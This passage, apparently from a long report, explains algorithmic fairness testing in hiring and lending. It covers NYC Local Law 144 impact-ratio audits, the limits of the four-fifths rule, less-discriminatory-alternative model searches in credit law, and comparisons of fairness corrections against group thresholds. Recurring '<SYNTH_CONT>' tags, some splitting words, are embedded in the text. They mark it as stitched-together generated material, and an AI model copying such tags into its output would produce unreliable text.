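The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how an employer can show that a test with unequal results is still related to the job. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Withdrawing the guidelines would leave employers with less official advice on how to test validity, though the Civil Rights Act would remain in force.

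States are also adding their own rules. New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025, as Schwartz & Perry describe. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Illinois has banned the use of AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions since January 2026. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require bias audits but lets courts consider an employer's testing when judging a discrimination claim. This provision gives employers a reason to collect evidence about validity and alternatives, which New York City's audit format doesn't cover.

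The city's audits also depend on a federal form, because New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines its racial and sex categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending those reports. If the reports end, the city will probably have to write the categories into its own law.

### The four-fifths rule

People often judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule from the federal guidelines. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, which means an impact ratio below 0.8, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

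Gerchick and colleagues quote the EEOC's description of the four-fifths rule as "merely a rule of thumb", and neither Local Law 144 nor the city's rules for applying it contain a threshold. It is therefore misleading for Barach to call the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, and for Galdon Clavell and González Sendino to write that Local Law 144 relies on it. Comparing a ratio with 0.8 can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

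One reason is that the ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. The next table gives two employers' results and, for each, the probability that a lottery for the same number of places would leave women at least as far behind.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Probability under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.75 | 46% |
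| Large employer | 1,700 of 10,000 (17%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 0.85 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

The small employer's impact ratio is below four fifths, but a lottery would produce a result like this almost half the time. If one of the 11 places had gone to a woman instead of a man, women would have had the higher selection rate. The large employer's ratio is above four fifths, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between men and women. If both had been selected at the same rate, 150 more women would have been selected.

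The numbers of applicants and selections in Local Law 144 audits are enough to judge whether chance could explain a gap between groups. Comparing a tool's predictions with a lottery's also requires evidence about how well people do the job.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. Suppose a tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women. The impact ratio is 0.84, which is above four fifths, but women are four times as likely to be rejected (20% compared with 5%). When most applicants pass, the impact ratio hides differences in rejection rates that matter to the people rejected.

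### Scores above the median

An auditor who uses the median can calculate a ratio for a scoring tool without knowing each employer's cutoff, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for relying on measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and the men's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 540 men and 460 women will score above the overall median, so the impact ratio published in the audit is 0.85, which is above four fifths. If the employer interviews the 100 highest-scoring applicants, about 60 will be men and 40 women, which is a ratio of about two thirds, well below four fifths.

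The error can be even larger when one group's scores are more spread out. Two groups with the same median have an impact ratio of 1.00 under the city's method, even if nearly all of the top scores belong to one of them. Gerchick and colleagues cite proposals for measures that account for cutoffs better. The simplest improvement would be to report the ratio at each employer's cutoff alongside the ratio at the median.

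Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can cause a similar problem. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. One selects 200 men and 120 women, and the other selects 120 men and 200 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.60, with women selected less often at the first and men at the second. The pooled audit shows 320 men and 320 women selected, for a ratio of 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

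The rules require audits to use real data when there is enough of it, and an employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records to a pooled audit, although Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that the law sets no data requirements. The rules don't require recent data or data from New York, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect from the mix of applicants in some published audits that the data came from elsewhere.

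### What employers have published

Few employers have posted an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study of 267 employers in which researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report.

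A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The software may not score anyone, or the employer may have decided that the software's output carries too little weight in hiring for the law to apply. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer complied. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

Two studies of the published audits report compatible results on how often impact ratios fall below 0.8, although one counts ratios and the other counts audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Null Compliance* examined 386 impact ratios from 13 reports and found that 96% were above 0.8. In their own larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. If 4% of all ratios are below 0.8, each audit contains about 20 ratios, and the ratios vary independently, then around 56% of audits would have at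 least one low ratio.

Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios in comparisons by race, and by race and sex together, but none in comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of these low ratios are probably due to chance, because comparisons by race involve more and smaller groups.

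The published audits may also be unrepresentative. The researchers in the Consumer Reports study suspected that employers post favourable audits and withhold the others. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers may consider the city's fines the smaller risk. If so, the tools with the widest disparities are the least likely to appear in any study.

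Many audits contain basic errors or gaps. No impact ratio should exceed 1, since each rate is divided by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. Most audits also lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Despite such problems, one auditor said tools had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Another report, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.

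### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

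Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits itself. They note that the city had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers already known to have published an audit, so its check left out employers that had published nothing, where violations may be more common.

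The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have sent them a notice.

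The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more audits with fewer errors, but they would still contain only selection rates and impact ratios unless the city also changed its rules. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which could also compare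 the tools with other ways of hiring.

### Changing only the name

Impact ratios compare groups whose qualifications may differ. A matched-résumé test removes that difference by submitting the same résumé twice, changing only a detail such as the applicant's name, and comparing the results. Anyone with access to a screening tool can run this test, including when the tool is a language model that reads résumés as text.

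Suppose a tester submits 1,000 résumés, first with a man's name and then with a woman's. The tool accepts 150 under both names, 60 only under the man's name and 40 only under the woman's. The selection rates are 21% and 19%, but only the 100 résumés whose result changed provide evidence of bias. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time, so the tester would need more résumés to be confident.

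The tester should also submit some résumés twice, unchanged, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If about 100 of 1,000 results change even when the name stays the same, most of the changes in the main test reflect inconsistency, and any bias is in the difference between the 60 and the 40.

Recruiters can serve as a baseline in the same test. Each recruiter should see only one version of a résumé, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. A simple rule, such as requiring five years of experience, doesn't need this test because it doesn't use the applicant's name.

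Such a rule can still produce a wide disparity, as the two-variable formula did in Broward County without using race. If the five-year rule selects fewer women because they have less experience on average, both résumés in every matched pair will still get the same answer. The matched test detects only different treatment of otherwise identical résumés, so an assessor also needs the impact ratio, which detects unequal results from any cause, and a measure of how well the selected people do the job.

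Barach's method extends the matched test to details associated with a group. The software replaces a person's sex, race and similar features with those of the advantaged group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Barach tested it on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as selection. Checking the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people these features had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

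This comparison favours the method because Barach defined a harmed person as someone whose outcome changes under the same substitution the method performs. Any approach that didn't use the substitution would look worse. Barach tested the method on the COMPAS data but not on real job applications, so its value in hiring is unproven.

Reversing the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but the ratio stayed below 0.8. The features that Barach treated as legitimate qualifications, such as education and weekly hours, were also associated with sex and race. Whether an employer should use them depends on how well they predict job performance, which census records of income don't measure.

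## Credit scoring: comparing a model with other models that work as well

New York City's audits don't cover alternatives to a hiring tool, but in an American lawsuit over lending, an alternative can decide the case. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every kind of credit, and the federal Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing credit. Under both laws, courts and agencies have long used the same three steps as in employment cases, so a rejected applicant can still win at the last step by producing a less discriminatory alternative to the lender's scoring model.

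In a lending case, the lender's own model is the baseline, and the applicant has to find another model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. This reverses the roles in the earlier comparisons, where the baseline was a two-variable formula that COMPAS had to beat to justify its complexity.

### Equal accuracy, unequal disparities

Such alternatives often exist because many models can be almost equally accurate but make different predictions about individuals (model multiplicity). Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 800 of each would repay. A lender could use either of these models.

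| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 850 | 810 |
| Women approved | 750 | 790 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Approved applicants who default | 160 | 160 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Model A might rely on the length of a person's credit history and model B on rent payments, so each would approve some good borrowers whom the other rejects. The lender would make the same number of loans and have the same number of defaults with either model. A developer who looked only at those totals would have no reason to prefer model B, despite its narrower gap.

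### Finding the range of disparities

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed a way to search for such models. It has five steps:

1. Measure the average error of the model in use, called the benchmark.
2. Decide how much extra error is acceptable. If the benchmark's error is 0.200 and the tolerance is 1%, the limit is 0.202.
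3. Choose a family of models, such as all logistic regressions on a certain list of variables. Those with an error no higher than the limit are the "set of good models".
4. Choose a measure of disparity, such as the difference between two groups' average scores.
5. Find the smallest and largest disparities in the set, and compare the benchmark's disparity with them.

The set is usually too large to check one model at a time, so the software searches for the model that minimizes disparity plus a penalty for error above the limit. It adjusts the penalty until it finds the smallest disparity that the limit allows. The result can be a mixture of two models, with one picked at random to score each person. A lender might find that hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

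Many other methods set a limit on disparity and then look for the most accurate model. Coston and colleagues instead set a limit on error, because a lender can more easily name an acceptable default rate than an acceptable difference in scores between groups.

They tested the method on 7,414 applications for personal loans from new customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They compared applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions with everyone else. By their figures, about 41% of applications from the disadvantaged regions led to a loan, compared with 46% of the others.

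The bank learns whether someone defaults only if it makes the loan, so this is another case of selective labels. Coston and colleagues trained a model on the funded loans and used its predictions in place of the missing outcomes. They simulated both the bank's decisions and the defaults so that they could check the results against an outcome for every applicant. In this simulation, their method reduced the gap in average predicted risk while keeping the AUC close to the benchmark's. Testing on funded applicants alone understated every model's disparity.

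The simulation is an easier test than real lending. It generated decisions and defaults from the recorded facts alone, so the simulated bank never had relevant information that was missing from the file. The simulation was also based on few defaults. Only 2.0% of funded loans, about 67, defaulted within five months, and Coston and colleagues built the simulation from a fifth of the applicants, which would include about 13 of those defaults.

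### COMPAS against its competitors

Coston and colleagues also applied the method to ProPublica's data on Broward County. They searched logistic regressions that used only age and the number of earlier offences, and kept those with an error within 1% of COMPAS's on the training data. The table shows how much higher the average prediction was for black defendants than for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

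| | Smallest gap in the set | Largest gap in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger disparity than any model in the set on all three measures. Coston and colleagues conclude that its disparity is "unjustified", because a competing model could reduce it without predicting worse. But no model in the set eliminated the gap among people who did not reoffend, so removing it completely may reduce accuracy.

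The smallest gap in the first row may not be the fairest. In ProPublica's counts, the base rate was 12 percentage points higher for black defendants, so average scores that matched each group's base rate would differ by about 0.12. A model with a gap of −0.060 therefore understates the recorded risk of black defendants relative to white defendants. Whether that is a fault depends partly on how much the arrest records reflect policing.

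The COMPAS result also seems to conflict with Dressel and Farid's finding that a formula using age and previous convictions made almost the same pattern of errors as COMPAS, but Dressel and Farid counted wrong flags at a threshold, while Coston and colleagues compared average scores, which depend on how spread out the scores are. Moving every score halfway towards the overall average would halve the gap in average scores without changing anyone's rank. A court that switched models but flagged the same number of people might therefore see less improvement than the table suggests.

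### Why past data can mislead a court

A plaintiff with the lender's records can almost always use them to find a model that looks better. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why this proves little. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that approves exactly those who repaid among the applicants from before the model went into use, and approves everyone who applied afterwards. This rule is perfectly accurate on the earlier data and has no disparity on the later data.

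A less extreme version is easier to mistake for a real improvement. Suppose the audit data cover 100 men and 100 women whose outcomes are all known, and the lender approves anyone whose debts are below a certain share of income. The plaintiff proposes the same rule with ten exceptions. The exceptions reject five men the lender approved who then defaulted, and approve five women the lender rejected who would have repaid. Each exception applies only to an applicant with an exact income, such as $3,417 a month.

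| | Lender's rule | Rule with ten exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit data: men approved | 60 | 55 |
| Audit data: women approved | 50 | 55 |
| Audit data: accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| 200 similar new applicants: men approved | 60 | 60 |
| 200 similar new applicants: women approved | 50 | 50 |
| 200 similar new applicants: accuracy | 75% | 75% |

On the audit data, the new rule is more accurate and has no disparity. Among new applicants, hardly anyone will have one of those ten exact incomes, so the two rules will almost always make the same decisions. The new rule is overfitted, because its exceptions describe ten particular people and contain no information about anyone else.

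A judge would notice a list of exact incomes, but a complex model can memorise people less visibly. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts that a person will do whatever the most similar person in its training data did. It predicts correctly for everyone in that data, because each person is most similar to themselves.

Developers normally guard against overfitting by testing a model on people whose data was not used to build it, as in nested cross-validation. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court cannot do this, because the plaintiff could have used all the available data to build the alternative model.

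They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on future applicants. It must be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original model and to have a significantly smaller difference in selection rates. For two models of the same type, such as two logistic regressions, a court can usually just compare their results on a representative dataset. If the lender had few records and therefore used a logistic regression, and the plaintiff offers a large neural network, the court should also consider that the network is more likely to have overfitted.

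This standard is vaguer than a numerical test, and the two sides' experts will disagree about what is reasonable. But a purely numerical test on past data would let almost any plaintiff win. The reasonableness standard should also help plaintiffs who propose a simpler model than the lender's. If a formula with three variables matches a complex model on past data and has a smaller disparity, overfitting is unlikely to explain the result.

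The choice of data also depends on the purpose of the case. Suppose two models looked equally fair when the lender chose between them, but a year of applications shows that the rejected one would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that data from before the model's use are better for deciding whether the lender did wrong, since the lender couldn't have known about the later data. All the data are relevant to deciding which model the lender should use next. Laufer and colleagues leave open how a court should reconcile these aims.

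### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Laufer and colleagues prove that when groups have different repayment rates, some disparity is unavoidable only for extremely accurate models. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves, minus a penalty that rises with the share of bad borrowers it approves. A lender can therefore argue that different repayment rates make some disparity necessary only if its model is extremely accurate.

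Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 80% of one group and 70% of the other would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so the approval rates would differ by ten percentage points. The lender could close the gap by turning away 100 good borrowers from the first group. It would still approve 1,400 of the 1,500 good borrowers, or 93%, and none of the bad ones. If the two shares are weighted equally, usefulness is the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of bad ones approved. Any model with a usefulness of 0.93 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no disparity in approval rates. For example, a model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones has a usefulness of 0.50.

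The proof relies on knowing in advance who will repay, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the alternative. But it does mean a lender with an ordinary model can't call its disparity mathematically unavoidable just because repayment rates differ.

Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information about the population could efficiently find a model almost as good as the least discriminatory one. This also weakens the defence that the search would take too long, even though finding the least discriminatory model itself is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. If an alternative has to be significantly less discriminatory to count, a plaintiff is unlikely to find one when the lender already uses a model that is almost as good as the best.

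### What a simple search achieves

Laufer and colleagues tried a search that any developer could run. They trained 100 versions of the same type of model, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random starting numbers, called seeds. They chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of people, and measured its performance on a third. The table shows how the chosen version differed from the average version on the Adult dataset, where the task is predicting which Americans earned more than $50,000 a year.

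| | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |

The search reduced the gap for every type of model. It also made the random forests slightly more useful and the logistic regression slightly less useful. On a much smaller German dataset about creditworthiness, where the gap was already small, the search did not significantly reduce it.

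These gains are modest, but the method changes only the randomness in training. Laufer and colleagues note that a developer could also include disparity in the quantity the model minimises, or use knowledge of which variables stand in for group membership.

A lender that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, even if the search succeeds. With resampled random forests, the chosen version had the smallest gap among the third set of people in only 37% of runs. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for having considered and rejected a fairer model.

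### How much accuracy a lender may give up

The best-known dispute over this question concerned Upstart, an American company whose model scores applicants for personal loans. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model's fairness from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. The firm looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. Upstart and the firm could not agree on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough that Upstart should have to adopt an alternative, and the monitorship ended with the question unresolved.

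The law gives little guidance. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, list official wordings that range from "equally effective" to "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". They report that few lenders apply a fixed rule, but that three standards are common in practice:

- The alternative's performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's.
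- Its performance is within the current model's confidence interval.
- It still outperforms an earlier version of the lender's system.

These standards can allow very different losses of accuracy. Suppose the current model is 85% accurate and the previous one was 80% accurate. The standard based on the earlier version allows a loss of almost five points. The confidence interval allows about 1.6 points if the lender tested the model on 2,000 people, but less than 0.2 points if it tested on 200,000. Under the confidence interval standard, a lender with more data would have less room to reduce its disparity, which is hard to justify as fair.

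A tolerance of one or two points can also be too generous when defaults are rare. Among the funded Australian loans, a baseline that predicted no default for anyone would have been within about two points of a perfect model. A tolerance stated in the lender's own terms, such as additional defaults per 1,000 loans, would be better.

### Two legal tests applied to the same models

American consumer law also prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Gillis and colleagues simulated how this unfairness test and the disparate-impact test would treat alternatives to the same model.

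The researchers trained many versions of five common types of model, some with software designed to reduce disparities, and kept between 250 and 464 models for each of three datasets: Adult, German, and a set of mortgage applications from the Boston area. For disparate impact, they accepted any alternative that lost no more than a fixed amount of accuracy, up to 2%. For unfairness, they required an alternative to reduce disparity by between one and four points for each point of accuracy it lost, depending on how strict the test was.

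Some models passed only the disparate-impact test, and others passed only the unfairness test. On the Adult data, one alternative reduced the disparity by only 0.75% but lost less than 1% of accuracy, so it passed the more lenient versions of the disparate-impact test but failed every version of the unfairness test. On the German data, some alternatives almost eliminated the disparity but lost 4.5% of accuracy. They lost too much accuracy to pass the disparate-impact test, but they can pass the unfairness test because they reduced the disparity so much.

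On the mortgage data, one alternative was more accurate than the baseline and had a smaller disparity. This shows that such a model can exist, but not how often a real lender would find one, because Gillis and colleagues deliberately chose a baseline that other models could beat on both measures. They also compared hundreds of models on the same test data, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. The mortgage models predicted whether a lender had approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a model can be accurate at that task by copying biased decisions.

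The simulation's results depend heavily on which test is used to weigh accuracy against disparity, and regulators have not chosen one. A fixed limit on lost accuracy rules out a much fairer model that falls just beyond the limit, while an exchange rate between accuracy and disparity requires someone to set the rate. Gillis and colleagues present their versions of both tests as possible readings of the law.

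### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area. In April 2025 an executive order called disparate-impact liability a threat to "meritocracy". On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had never taken this position, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

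The rule changes only the bureau's interpretation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with that interpretation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed a case in Washington, D.C., in May. Two of these plaintiffs are companies: BLDS, which carries out statistical analyses for lenders and others, and SolasAI, which develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in October (Rouzer, *Trump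 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

Mortgage applicants have stronger protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Gillis and colleagues think changing this would probably require new legislation. A rejected mortgage applicant can still rely on a less discriminatory alternative in federal court, while someone refused a car loan or credit card first has to persuade the court that the bureau is wrong.

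The unfairness test is not a secure substitute at the federal level. In 2023 a federal court struck down the part of the bureau's guidance to examiners that treated discrimination as an unfair practice, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive practices, but Gillis and colleagues note that seven of these laws exempt most lenders.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general said in September guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, covering home lending, employment and housing.

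The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block New Jersey's rule in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarises its complaint. The association says the rule lets plaintiffs rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and makes the lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. It argues that the surest way to avoid liability would be to consider race, which federal law forbids in credit decisions.

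The searches described above partly answer that argument. In Laufer and colleagues' method, the developer uses applicants' group membership to choose between models, but the chosen model doesn't use it to score applicants. A court might still object to choosing a model for its effect on racial groups.

The burden of proof is a practical difficulty because a lender can't search every possible model, and so can't prove that no alternative exists. It could show that it searched a broad family of models and found none that was about as accurate and had a significantly smaller disparity. A court would then have to decide whether the search was thorough enough.

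## Fairness corrections tested against simple corrections

A lender that needs to reduce a disparity can look for a different model or correct the one it has. Researchers have published hundreds of correction methods, many of them elaborate. A correction usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so it should be tested against a baseline, just as a model should. The natural baseline is a simple correction that reduces the disparity by the same amount.

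Comparisons of fairness corrections have not always included the simple ones. In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) tested 28 ways of building a model, with and without corrections. They found that models without a correction were usually not fair enough, and that the simplest methods weren't necessarily the fairest. But they left out every method that adjusts a finished model, including one of the simplest corrections, setting a separate threshold for each group.

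### Three places to correct a model

Pre-processing methods change the training data. Some reweight it, as Amsterdam did, and others alter the variables so that they reveal less about a person's group. These methods work with any type of model, but they rarely come with a guarantee of how much accuracy the model will lose.

Other corrections change the training (in-processing). The software minimises prediction error and disparity together, or minimises error subject to a limit on disparity. An organisation that buys a finished model can't do this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats a common view that these methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

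In the last family, post-processing, the developer leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output, most simply by giving each group its own decision threshold. This requires only each person's score and group, plus some known outcomes for setting the thresholds.

### Overwriting predictions

The easiest test for a fairness correction is whether it beats deliberately making the model less accurate. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a baseline for this in *Fairea* by replacing a random share of a model's predictions with one constant answer. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) describes raising the share from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%. As the share grows, accuracy falls, but so does the disparity, because a constant answer treats everyone alike.

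Suppose a model is 85% accurate and selects 30% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size. A quarter of the people have the outcome the model predicts, so answering "no" for everyone would be 75% accurate. If a developer overwrites a random 40% of the predictions with "no", accuracy falls to about 81% and the gap in selection rates shrinks from ten percentage points to six. A correction that leaves a six-point gap is therefore worth using only if it is more than 81% accurate.

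Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied fairness corrections and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 15% of cases, the correction gave a worse trade-off than overwriting predictions. In the other 34%, it reduced accuracy and increased bias. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) later applied the same test to 17 corrections.

Passing this test is weak evidence for a correction, because overwriting ignores all the model's information about a person. Group thresholds are a harder baseline to beat.

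### A threshold for each group

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its model estimates everyone's chance of default correctly.

| Chance of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 200 |
| 30% | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | 200 | 300 |
| 80% | 100 | 200 |

The most accurate rule refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 50%. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a miss is an approved applicant who defaults. The next table compares this rule with two corrections.

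| | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 14.5% | 29.1% | 35.5% | 24.4% | 76.0% |
| Looser threshold for B | 14.5% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 51.1% | 74.0% |
| Both error rates equal | 29.1% | 29.1% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 72.7% |

In the second row, the lender also accepts 200 of the 300 group B applicants who have a 60% chance of default. Of these, 80 repay and 120 default, which adds a net 40 errors. Good borrowers in both groups are now equally likely to be refused, but the gap in miss rates is wider.

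The third row is the most accurate way to equalise both error rates, but it is hard to defend because it equalises them only by treating group A worse. The lender makes the same decisions about group B but refuses about 435 people in group A instead of 300, some of them picked at random.

### Undoing corrections to compare them

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier comparisons put group thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers usually set the thresholds to achieve exactly equal error rates, as in the third row, while allowing other methods a small gap. They also compared corrections built on different underlying models, so a method could do better because it started with a model that predicted better.

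To remove the first disadvantage, Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five points made random decisions unnecessary.

For the second, they undo each correction, a step they call unprocessing. They take the corrected model's scores and choose the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap between groups, and a corrected model is 79% accurate with a five-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. With its correction undone, the corrected model is 81% accurate, so the ordinary model has the better scores. If the ordinary model is still 80% accurate with thresholds that reduce its gap to five points, it is more accurate than the corrected model at the same level of fairness.

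Cruz and Hardt used six datasets. Five came from a large American census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance, and the sixth covered medical spending. They tried 20 combinations of models and corrections, each with 50 random settings, for a total of 1,000 models per test and 11,000 across 11 tests. They took the single model that was most accurate after unprocessing and set group thresholds for it at every permitted gap. Within the margin of error, no other model was more accurate at the same gap.

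The winning model was an ordinary set of boosted decision trees on two of the five census datasets, and boosted trees trained with a fairness method whose correction Cruz and Hardt had undone on the other three. Some fairness methods therefore seem to have produced slightly better scores, perhaps because they use more computing time. One took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

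The result also has a theoretical explanation. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, then group thresholds on those scores are close to the best possible correction for error rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites proofs that group thresholds are also the best rule when the aim is equal selection rates. Cruz and Hardt tested tabular data, where ordinary methods probably come close to the best possible scores, but not images or text. They measured fairness only by error rates.

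### The legal objection

Under the second rule in the lending example, some applicants in group B get a loan while applicants in group A with the same chance of default are refused because of their group. American law often forbids this when the groups are races or sexes. In employment, the U.S. Code (1995) prohibits using different cutoff scores for tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

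Congress added that ban in 1991, after a long dispute over a federal aptitude test. The US Employment Service had been converting applicants' scores into percentiles within their own racial group to remove the test's disparate impact. *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the Labor and Justice departments reached opposite conclusions about whether this was legal and fair.

An employer or lender that can't use group thresholds to make decisions can still use them as a baseline. They show how much accuracy must be lost to reduce disparity by a given amount with the existing scores. A correction that uses group membership only in training may be lawful, and an assessor can measure how much more accuracy it loses than the thresholds do for the same reduction in disparity.

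A fairness correction can fall short for reasons other than ignoring group membership. On the Adult census data, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that the best decision rules for an ordinary logistic regression clearly outperformed a method that corrects for unfairness during training. The paper attributes the difference to limitations of that method, not to the rules' use of group membership.

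### Retraining, averaging and abstaining

Even without a correction, a model's disparity can change when a developer retrains it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much predictions depend on which people happen to be in the training data. They resampled the data 101 times, trained a model on each sample, and compared the models' predictions for the same people. Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree about a person:

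self-consistency = 1 − (2 × yes votes × no votes) ÷ (models × (models − 1))

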